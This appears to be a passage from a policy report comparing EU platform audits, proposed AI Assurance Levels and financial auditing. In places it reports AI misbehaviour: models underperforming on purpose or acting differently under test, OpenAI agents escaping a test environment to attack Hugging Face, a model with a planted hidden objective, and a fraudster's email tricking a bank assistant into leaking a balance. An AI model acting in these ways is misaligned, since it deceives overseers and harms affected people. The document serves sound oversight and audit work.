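In a passage on inherent limitations, EY declines to give Google "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found the same statement in EY's 2024 audit of YouTube and similar ones in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. The audit therefore contains no overall conclusion about Google's algorithms, although the public might take it as a check on them.

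EY says it examined only certain aspects of the algorithms, to the extent needed for evidence on particular obligations. It adds that algorithms may not consistently work as intended or with enough precision, and may reproduce their programmers' biases.

The limited scope is a fair reason, because an auditor can confirm that users are able to switch off profiling without judging the rest of the recommender. EY likewise tested Google's internal controls as evidence of compliance but gave no separate opinion on their effectiveness. Such disclaimers are common in company audits.

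The point about unreliable algorithms is much less convincing, because the risk that an algorithm will go wrong is a large part of why people want it audited. If the auditor of the lender's assistant gave no assurance on its answers because language models make mistakes, the lender would have paid for nothing.

The disclaimer would matter less if the auditors had measured what the algorithms did, as the lender's auditor does by marking answers. But Holznagel found no sign of broad empirical testing, such as sending a platform many reports of illegal content and recording how it handled them. At YouTube, EY compared the recommender's code and documentation with the public description of its main parameters. This comparison is useful evidence that the description is accurate, but it does not measure how often YouTube recommends videos about self-harm to teenagers.

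The gap is most serious for the obligation to reduce systemic risks. Under the regulation, auditors must analyse whether a platform's measures are effective, and compare how it dealt with the risks before and after introducing them. If a recommender spreads harmful videos, an auditor with no view on its design or operation has little basis for calling the measures effective. Albert found that auditors in 2024 mostly checked whether a documented process existed. In at least three reports, auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch, but did not say whether any existing feature should have had one.

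The same caution applies to the later results for recommender systems. KPMG counted no negative conclusions on them in 2025, down from 13% to 25% in 2024, depending on the requirement. These requirements cover disclosing the main parameters and giving users options, including one without profiling, so a platform could meet all of them with a recommender that still promotes dangerous content.

### Different tests for the same obligation

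*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the public versions of four 2024 audit reports on three topics. The auditors' methods varied widely, even between reports by the same firm.

| Topic | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not confirm that the settings worked throughout the period |
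| Advertising to minors | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, without a method or figure | Accepted the age that users gave | Reached no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of an investigation |
| Advertising based on sensitive data | Found that advertisers could choose only from an approved list | Cited contracts that made others responsible for the data | Tested whether a filter blocked banned keywords |

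EY's method at YouTube provides better evidence of users' control than its method at Facebook, because a setting can be easy to find and still have no effect. At Facebook and Instagram, a 12-year-old who claimed to be 19 would count as an adult. TikTok's keyword filter might block an advertiser from targeting people by illness, but it would not show whether the advertiser could reach the same people through their viewing habits.

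Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok got worse conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube got positive ones for claims without supporting statistics. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern. But if the same thing happens more widely, auditors have a reason to describe their work vaguely, because admitting that evidence is weak makes a positive conclusion harder to defend.

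As a remedy, Solarova and colleagues propose simulating users. An auditor could create 100 accounts registered to 15-year-olds and 100 registered to adults, have them all watch the same videos, and compare the advertisements they receive. This would test what the platform does without relying on its explanations, which can be wrong. They cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to test accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never posted a comment.

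Simulated accounts also have weaknesses, since they may behave unlike real teenagers and a platform might recognise them as simulated. The critics saw only the published reports, and confidential annexes may describe more testing. Even so, readers can't credit an auditor for testing that the public report leaves out.

### The third round and ChatGPT

The third set of reports began to appear in late 2026, but some were still missing on 1 December, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, so there is no full count of the opinions to compare with KPMG's figures. The audits now also cover a code of conduct on disinformation for the first time, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

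Better criteria seem to have helped with the protection of minors. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the subject, and most companies now compare their practices with them. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected the argument and found the site non-compliant on protecting minors. FTI had reached the same conclusion the year before, so the guidelines can't fully explain the finding, but they do make it harder for a platform to rely on its own definition of adequate protection.

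Generative AI now features throughout the platforms' risk assessments. Scott and Jahangir report that Google has added the risks of people forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots and turning to AI when they are thinking about suicide. X acknowledges that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but it mostly discusses images made elsewhere, even though the Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated such images. An auditor who checked only that X had a documented risk process could easily miss that omission.

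ChatGPT is also becoming subject to these audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. The new duties, including the independent audit, apply to that function, so they may not cover answers ChatGPT gives without searching the web.

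No audit report on ChatGPT exists yet. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Under the regulation, the first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor must finish the report within a year after that. The report should therefore be ready by about the end of 2027. OpenAI may well change the underlying model several times in that year, and the auditor will have to choose samples that account for each important change.

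## Assurance levels proposed for frontier AI developers

EU law sets the level of assurance for platform audits, but there is no such rule for audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for these audits. The levels apply to "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best available. At higher levels, auditors look more at the whole company, including models that only its staff use, because a public model's good behavior may not be representative of the rest.

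### The four levels

The costs in the table are loose estimates from the paper.

| Level | Time | What the auditors can see | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internal workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
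| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any model, process or decision they choose, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer sells a chat model and has secretly trained a stronger one for its own engineers. At AAL-1, the auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack code. They also spend some time trying to get past the safeguards, read the documents they are given and interview a few key staff. This can reveal obvious gaps in the documents and any abilities that standard tests detect. But the auditors largely accept the company's statements without checking them, so they will probably not learn of the secret model.

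AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose, and compare the records of release decisions with what staff tell them. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They can expose careless work or a company that reports only its best results. They could still miss the secret model, because they examine samples and assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

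At AAL-3, the auditors also track how the company uses its computing power. If they can account for 95% of the year's total, a hidden training run can have used at most 5%. The company could not have hidden the stronger model if training it took 20%, but it could have if training took 3%. The auditors could also be fooled if someone had tampered with the monitoring.

AAL-4 auditors would not trust the monitoring until they had tested it. They would take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to employees who report undisclosed computing. Several independent teams would do the work. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to verifying an arms control treaty, and think it may one day be needed for an agreement on AI safety between the US and China.

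### Why the top two levels are out of reach

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. As an illustration, they say a leader might be any company that in the past year had a system within three months of the best available.

The proposal describes AAL-3 as very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. The main problem is showing that nothing important is missing. For example, an employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safety feature with a small change to the software. Auditors would have to watch for such acts continuously, and the records they would need are often the ones the company has most reason to keep secret.

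Some techniques could help with secrecy. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, let a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, but they still take too much computing power for practical use at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations on secure hardware that protects both sides' information, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

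### Two kinds of limited assurance

Under ISAE 3000, the level of assurance depends on how much risk of a wrong conclusion remains after the work. An AAL depends on the auditors' time and access, how much of the company they cover, and how much deception they could detect. More access usually leaves less risk, so the two approaches overlap. But AAL-1 and the lower ISAE 3000 level are both called "limited assurance", even though they can mean quite different things.

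Suppose a developer commits in its safety policy not to release a model that solves more than 20 of 100 specified hacking tasks, and states that its new model solved 12. An AAL-1 team spends three weeks running its own hacking tests and finds nothing alarming. Following an example in the paper, it might report that it found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This finding is about the model, and the team may not have checked the developer's figure of 12.

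An auditor giving limited assurance under ISAE 3000 would examine the developer's statement. The auditor would ask how staff ran and marked the test and perhaps re-mark some answers, but might never query the model. The auditor would then conclude that nothing had come to their attention to suggest the statement was materially wrong.

Now suppose that the model solved 24 tasks and an employee changed 12 of the passes to failures. If the ISAE 3000 auditor re-marked 20 of the 88 reported failures at random, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one changed result, and would then have to investigate. An auditor who relied mostly on asking questions might find nothing. But under ISAE 3000, a deliberate misstatement counts as a misstatement, and the company's word is never enough evidence on its own. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues list intentional concealment among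 the things an AAL-1 audit cannot detect.

The AAL-1 audit is more useful if the figure of 12 is accurate but a skilled hacker could get the same model to solve 35 tasks. The ISAE 3000 conclusion would stand because the developer's statement would still be true. The AAL-1 team might notice the problem, though according to the paper, this level can miss abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out.

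Reasonable assurance doesn't closely match any level on the scale either. AAL-2 auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them, but an auditor giving reasonable assurance cannot simply assume this. AAL-3 auditors monitor the company continuously for years, which is far more than a company audit involves.

### Recent reviews on the scale

Brundage and colleagues consider METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report to be one of the first AAL-1 audits. The classification seems fair, although it is not entirely independent because three of the paper's many authors work at METR.

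METR's March 2026 review of the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 probably belongs at AAL-1 too, since it dealt mainly with one model and one kind of risk. Readers would want a level of assurance to indicate how likely METR is to be wrong, but METR's phrase "very low but not negligible" describes only the size of the risk.

In the May 2026 review of risks from automated research, METR relied heavily on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. In this respect the review is closer to AAL-2, where auditors are meant to draw their conclusions mainly from direct evidence. But the review covered a single kind of risk, while an AAL-2 audit also covers the company's practices more broadly.

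METR's pilot report is hard to place for a different reason, since it covered four companies in a window of only a month.

The METR team with "employee-like access" at Anthropic is even harder to assign to an assurance level. Brundage and colleagues suggest embedding auditors to provide the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 needs. But AAL-3 auditors must also be free to examine anything, and someone other than the company must pay them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes the plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in September. Under the plan, embedded evaluators could publish their findings, and Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary information but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because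 evaluators may come to see the staff as friends.

A single AAL describes these reviews poorly because each is stronger in some respects than in others. Reviewers could tell readers more by stating the time, access and scope separately.

### Laws and pilots

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, lets developers design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law makes government bodies responsible for verifying the companies' claims. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Neither law requires a yearly independent audit, so neither needs to specify a level of assurance.

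In July 2026, Illinois adopted an audit requirement that has "no analog in California or New York law", according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements and to describe any "material deviations". The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report.

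The audit provisions do not specify a level of assurance. They require the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants normally use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial accounts, which would point to reasonable assurance. But an AI testing firm could argue that the phrase means whatever standards AI auditors generally accept, and AI auditors have not yet agreed on any. Two developers could therefore buy audits of very different depth and both claim to have met the requirement.

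California has since begun to regulate who may do this work. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the bills, describes two laws passed in 2026. AB 1405 bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits, and under SB 813, a state agency is to develop standards for independent verifiers. Those standards could include levels of assurance. The agency has until January 2028 to certify the verifiers, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

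The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing. Fortune (2026) reports that some people read the code and the AI Act together as implying a need for independent auditors. Evaluators need free access to do their work, but even on that reading, it does not determine how sure they must be of their conclusions.

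In December, the six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies have until 31 January to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls. An auditor hired on 31 December may therefore have to accept the job a month before knowing which standards to test the controls against.

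Brundage now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he writes that AVERI plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become the auditor, and it does not seem to have published a completed pilot. The January paper suggested that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, the last two only if large investments began soon. The date for AAL-3 now looks optimistic, since some leading developers are only just agreeing to hire an auditor.

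### Objections

One objection is that an AAL measures the auditors' effort and access, not how often they are right. Suppose two teams each spend three weeks on AAL-1 audits of 100 systems, ten of which are unsafe. One team catches nine of the ten and the other catches four. Both teams' reports would carry the same AAL-1 label, but if neither team raises false alarms, about 1% of the systems cleared by the first team would be unsafe, compared with about 6% for the second.

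Access can also be less useful than it appears. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Even good access does not guarantee a good test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want.

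Brundage and colleagues call their levels preliminary sketches and propose an oversight body to define them more rigorously. They also want someone to measure whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would expose inconsistent auditors, but two teams using the same weak tests could agree and both be wrong. Testing auditors on systems with known faults would be more informative. The assurance levels in ISAE 3000 also lack measured error rates.

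An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would be 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer covered by the Illinois law, which seems affordable. But the maximum fine for a first violation is also $1 million, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit. Cost may be a bigger problem for the auditors. METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI attacked the company Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits, as much as the paper's estimate for some entire AAL-1 audits. METR relied on OpenAI, the company it was investigating, to supply those credits for free.

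Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce some costs, but say auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow. They also want the field to move away from having audited companies pay their auditors directly, and call for progress on this by the end of 2026.

The labels may also reassure people too much. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards, but a developer could still advertise that it had been "independently audited". They want every report to state its level, scope and exclusions, with a standard summary for the public. The summary should help people who read it, but some customers may see only the advertisement.

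A high assurance level can also mislead readers, because it describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. Auditors with full access for several years could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards were very poor, and the developer could still truthfully say it had undergone a "high assurance" audit. Customers therefore need to see the conclusion next to the level.

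## Where the comparison with financial audit fails for general-purpose AI

Campaigners and lawmakers often defend AI audits by comparing them with financial audits. The Transparency Coalition, for example, writes that AI auditors "will act like financial accounting firms". A California Legislature analysis quotes similar reasoning from the legislator who introduced AB 1405, the state's new law on AI auditors. Mökander finds the comparison useful but warns that it "only goes so far", because people can carry assumptions from one field into another without checking them.

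The comparison with financial audit fits the lender's assistant fairly well. It is harder to apply to the general-purpose model underneath, because the public mainly wants to know whether that model is safe.

### Finished years and open futures

A company's accounts describe a completed year in a fixed number of statements. Someone who asks whether a general-purpose model is safe is usually asking about its future behavior as well as its past behavior, including in uses that nobody has listed. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings, and that experts disagree about the key risks.

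Financial accounts also contain many predictions. A bank's reported profit depends partly on its estimate of how many borrowers will default. Auditors must consider whether a company is a "going concern", meaning it can stay in business, usually for at least the next year. They also report on forecasts. Under the international standard for that work, they give limited assurance on the assumptions, say whether the forecast follows from them, and warn that actual results will probably differ.

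Auditors can check the bank's estimate against its past predictions and later payments. Suppose the bank expects 2% of its 100,000 loans to default. The auditor can compare the bank's predictions for each of the past ten years with the actual default rates. If the actual rate was usually between 1.7% and 2.4%, the estimate looks reasonable. If it was above the prediction every year, the auditor would suspect the bank of understating defaults to raise its reported profits. An auditor who signs in March can also see which borrowers paid in January and February.

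A developer could build up the same kind of history by publishing, before each release, the error rate it expects on, say, coding questions. An auditor could later compare these forecasts with the results. This might work well for common uses that change slowly, but it would not help much with an ability that no earlier model had. The bank's history is useful partly because this year's borrowers behave much like last year's, whereas people who want to misuse a model look for whatever the developer failed to predict.

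Auditors can therefore give opinions about the future when they have a track record and a clear outcome to judge, such as whether a company will fail within the year. "Safe" covers many outcomes, and a new model has almost no track record for the most worrying of them. The accountants' reply justifies opinions on some forecasts about AI, but not a general opinion that a model will be safe.

### Nothing to reconcile the answers with

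Bookkeepers record every transaction twice. When a company sells goods on credit for £1,000, they add £1,000 to its sales and £1,000 to what its customers owe. If the two sides of the ledger don't balance, somebody has made a mistake. The auditor can also check the ledger against outside records. If the company has recorded £1,000,000 in the bank and the bank reports £940,000, the auditor finds a £60,000 discrepancy.

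These checks don't stop every fraud. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist, although its auditor had approved its accounts for years. But whether the money was in the bank was a question of fact, and two Philippine banks exposed the false claim by saying that Wirecard was not their customer.

A financial auditor can check a company's reported cash balance with its bank. But if a developer reports that its model gave dangerous advice 2,000 times last year, an auditor has no outside total to compare with that figure. The three partial substitutes are incident records, usage logs and repeat tests by independent teams.

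The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on how often people notice and report problems. Suppose one model gives 10,000 harmful answers and users report one in 500, while another gives 2,000 and users report one in 100. Both developers receive 20 reports, even though the first model gave five times as many harmful answers.

The details of an incident may also stay with the company. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. California's law on frontier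 AI did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because the law defines critical incidents narrowly.

Usage logs are more complete, and comparing the lender's log with the provider's can reveal answers missing from one of them. But matching logs show only that the model gave an answer, which may still have been harmful.

Repeat tests come closest to a second opinion on the behaviour itself. If two teams write their own questions and find similar error rates, the result is less likely to be due to one team's mistake. But if the model recognises tests and behaves differently during them, both teams' results could be misleading.

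Goyal and colleagues tested a method that might eventually work more like a bank confirmation. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and simulated a dishonest developer who answers an auditor's query with the classifier's response to a different input. A second program acted as the auditor and tried to detect the switched responses. Access to the classifier's internal calculations made a decisive difference, and the layers nearest the input helped most. For estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups, extra queries and computing power mattered more than this access.

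A model's internal calculations could therefore provide a second record that should agree with the reported answer. However, these classifiers were tiny compared with a chatbot. An auditor would also need to get the internal record from somewhere the developer couldn't alter it, and would then know only that the answer was genuine.

The objection about cross-checks therefore mostly stands, because the auditor has no total that the model's harmful answers must add up to, and so no obvious sign when some are missing. These substitutes are still worth having, and a developer that keeps good logs and allows repeat tests deserves more trust than one that doesn't.

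### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

Financial accounts are designed so that they can be added together. If two subsidiaries that don't trade with each other earn £4 million and £6 million, together they earn £10 million. An auditor who has checked both subsidiaries has done much of the work of checking the total.

Brundage and colleagues argue that the same reasoning misleads people about AI developers. They use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion about the whole that someone wrongly draws from a part. The auditor may be quite right about the part. They describe four ways this can happen:

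| Abstraction error | What the auditor correctly finds | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness | The developer controls its public chat model well | A version for one customer, or an internal tool with wider permissions, has weaker controls |
| Configuration drift | The system passed its tests in March | In April the developer loosened a filter or connected a new tool |
| Non-compositional safety | Each component is safe by itself | The components are dangerous together |
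| Boundary mismatch | Attackers cannot get in through the public service | A thief could copy the model from the training computers and run it without the safeguards |

Non-compositional safety is probably the least familiar of these to an accountant. Suppose the lender gives its assistant one tool that reads incoming emails, one that looks up customers' accounts and one that sends emails. The auditor tests each tool by itself, trying 1,000 times to make it leak a customer's balance, and every attempt fails. The email reader has no access to accounts. The lookup tool passes balances only to the assistant. The sending tool will send any text to any address, but it has no account data during its test.

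After the launch, a fraudster writes to the lender in a customer's name, says that the customer has a new email address, and asks for the latest balance. The assistant reads the message, looks up the balance and sends it to the fraudster. Each tool worked as it had in its test, but nobody had tested whether the assistant checks who is asking before it passes information from one tool to another.

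An auditor who tests only the model might also overestimate the risk. Brundage and colleagues note that strong controls elsewhere in a system can keep the risk low even when the model itself has worrying abilities.

The parts of a company also interact, but accounting has rules for this. If one subsidiary sells goods to another at a profit and the buyer still holds them, adding up the two subsidiaries' profits would include money the group hasn't earned. The rules require the auditor to look for such sales and specify how to remove the profit. Nobody has a comparable rule for calculating the risk when an AI system can both read email and look up accounts.

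The better reply is that the auditor should test the assembled system. This is good advice for the lender's assistant, where a few dozen impersonation attempts would probably have exposed the fault. It is much harder to follow for a general-purpose model, because other companies connect the model to their own tools. Ten optional tools allow 1,024 combinations, and 20 allow more than a million.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the developer as a whole, including its models, systems, computing hardware and decision-making. That should reduce portfolio blindness and boundary mismatch, since the neglected model and the badly protected computers both belong to the developer. But an audit of the developer can't cover the combinations that customers build elsewhere. On this point, the comparison with company accounts, which works for a finished product with a known set of tools,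 fails for a model that thousands of others will build on.

### Rules, licences, inspectors and lawsuits

An investor who relies on an auditor's report also relies on the institutions behind it. Most of the equivalent institutions for AI are missing or very new.

| Institution | Company audits | AI audits in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared rules | Companies in one market mostly follow the same accounting rules | Several competing standards, plus developers' own policies |
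| Licensing | Auditors must qualify and can lose their licence | A new registration law in California, but no general licence |
| Inspection | Public bodies reopen a selection of each large firm's audits | No regular inspector of AI auditors as a group |
| Liability | Clients, and sometimes investors, can sue a negligent auditor | Largely untested |

Accountants who do AI work bring some of these institutions with them, such as peer review and an ethics code, but a specialist testing firm may have none.

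California has gone furthest on licensing. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Under a companion law, organisations designated by the state to verify AI systems will have to report annually to a state agency and the Legislature (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). These reports are useful, but much weaker than having an inspector check the auditor's files and work.

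Under Illinois's independence rule, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that a bipartisan bill in Congress would require independent audits of large frontier developers nationwide. The House referred the bill to committee in July 2026.

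Liability rules for AI could easily encourage lenient audits. In company audits, the threat of a lawsuit gives the auditor a reason to be careful. Under an early draft of SB 813, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". It would have given developers good reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The official summary of the final law no longer includes the presumption.

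Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, arguing that it would make audits mandatory before there were comprehensive standards or qualified auditors. The bill author's office instead described an enrolment process with minimum standards for the auditors who enrol. The groups still had a point about the shortage of agreed standards and trained auditors. Lam and colleagues report from their own experience that an AI auditor who adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires risks losing clients to other auditors.

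Financial auditing began in much the same condition, and waiting for perfect institutions would have delayed it by 158 years. Britain required audited accounts in 1844, before it had any public accountancy bodies. The US did not create the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms, until 2002, after the energy company Enron had collapsed. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting for it.

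PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures probably overstate the problem, since inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, and weak evidence does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Even so, they come from a field with detailed rules, licensed staff and a well-funded inspector. Nobody can give the equivalent figure for AI audits, but it is unlikely to be lower.

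Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Nothing about AI makes such a body impossible. The lack of institutions is therefore a serious reason to distrust AI audit reports today, but it does little to show that the method can never work.

### Comfort and verification

Power's charge that audits produce comfort applies even where all the institutions exist. Verma and colleagues quote Power's related idea that auditing is "an active process of making things auditable". Suppose a developer worries about how its model answers people in a mental health crisis. It could spend money on improving those answers, or on a committee that meets monthly and keeps minutes. An auditor can check the minutes in an afternoon. If a favourable report depends mainly on them, the developer will make sure they are in good order, whether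 or not the answers improve.

The EU platform audits provide some support for this, because the auditors examined many documented processes but declined to give assurance on the algorithms. In a worse example from aviation, Brundage and colleagues recount how the US regulator gradually let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX, a plane whose two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator felt "undue pressure" from managers.

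Legal advice may push AI audits the same way. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege. This is normal advice from a law firm, but a developer that follows it has a reason to prefer a vague report. When outsiders can't see how an auditor worked, they have to trust the auditor instead of the company, and then somebody has to audit the auditor. Lam and colleagues call this the "regress of mistrust", another phrase they borrow from Power.

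Defenders of auditing can answer that its successes are mostly invisible. Companies correct many errors before they publish their accounts, and some managers never attempt a fraud because they expect the auditor to find it. Deterred fraud is hard to measure, but an experiment on public spending comes close. In a paper published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages faced the usual 4% chance of a government audit, and others knew that an audit was certain. Guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points.

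Another experiment supports both sides, showing that an audit can be close to pure ritual but can also verify something. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors regularly recorded pollution just below the legal limit when the real level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a sample of their readings checked. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

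Neither experiment involved company accounts, and Brundage and colleagues conclude that financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. Still, Power's criticism seems to apply more to badly arranged audits than to auditing in general. The Gujarat result is particularly relevant to AI because developers also usually choose and pay their own auditors.

Researchers can also test AI auditors by training a model with a hidden fault and seeing whether the auditors find it, whereas nobody can easily plant a fraud in a real company to test its auditors. Goyal and colleagues cite one such exercise, in which a team with access to the model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Results like these could help readers judge which audits are likely to detect hidden faults.

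People outside the developer can also help. Mökander describes a social science tradition in which an "audit" is an experiment designed to uncover discrimination. In the best-known example, researchers answered job advertisements with similar made-up CVs, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more calls back than those with Black-sounding names. No employer had commissioned that audit, and it was not meant to reassure anyone.

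### Narrowing the claim

Many of these difficulties shrink if the developer makes a narrower claim. Instead of claiming that its model is safe, it could state that one version, with a listed set of tools and filters, misstated at most 1% of fees when answering a lender's customers from January to March.

Because the claim covers a past period, the auditor does not have to predict anything. The stated use gives the auditor a list of answers to sample from. Because the version, tools and filters are fixed, the auditor can test the assembled system instead of guessing how different combinations would behave. The narrower claim also restores a cross-check, because the auditor can compare each answer with the lender's own fee table, whereas no such table exists for advice on grief or on whether to change jobs.

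Lam and colleagues argue that a precise scope also makes audits easier to compare and lets a company with hundreds of algorithms have many of them audited in the same way. But they warn that very restrictive requirements can turn the audit into a checklist.

A developer can choose which claims to make. Suppose a model has 50 common uses and performs well in 40 of them. The developer commissions reports on 20 of the good ones and gets 20 clean reports. If somebody else had picked 20 uses at random, the chance of avoiding all ten bad ones would have been about 0.3%. Twenty clean reports are therefore strong evidence if a regulator picked the uses at random, but very weak evidence if the developer chose them. Letting an outsider choose would be a simple improvement, although the outsider could choose only from uses that somebody had thought to list.

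Misuse is harder to include in an audit. If a model answers a billion questions a month and 99.9% of them belong to an audited use, a million do not. Most of those million are probably harmless, but someone who wants help with a weapon is unlikely to stay within the stated uses, so the rest may include the questions the public worries about most.

Some harms don't appear in any single answer. Brundage and colleagues list emotional dependence on AI among the risks that auditors should cover. Suppose a lonely person talks to a chat model every evening for a year and gradually stops seeing friends. An auditor who marked all the replies might find each one kind and accurate, so a claim that the error rate was zero would be true.

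Illinois has narrowed the question differently. Auditors there will report on whether the developer followed the law, which requires it to publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to Cooley, the framework must cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models, so the audit covers more than the public product. An auditor should be able to answer this question because it concerns past conduct. But the developer writes the framework itself, so the standard may be low.

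A developer's claims about how it responds to problems can cover some uses that nobody listed. For example, the developer might state that it investigated every report of serious harm within 72 hours. An auditor could test that claim against complaint records, and it would cover a misuse that nobody had foreseen at the start of the year. It would not cover unreported harm or show whether the investigations led to a fix.

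Several narrow claims are more informative than one, especially if an outsider chose them, but even together they do not establish that the model is safe. The auditor can at least warn readers against drawing that conclusion. The report on the lender's assistant could end its first paragraph with the warning, "We did not examine any other uses of this model, and this report is not evidence about them."
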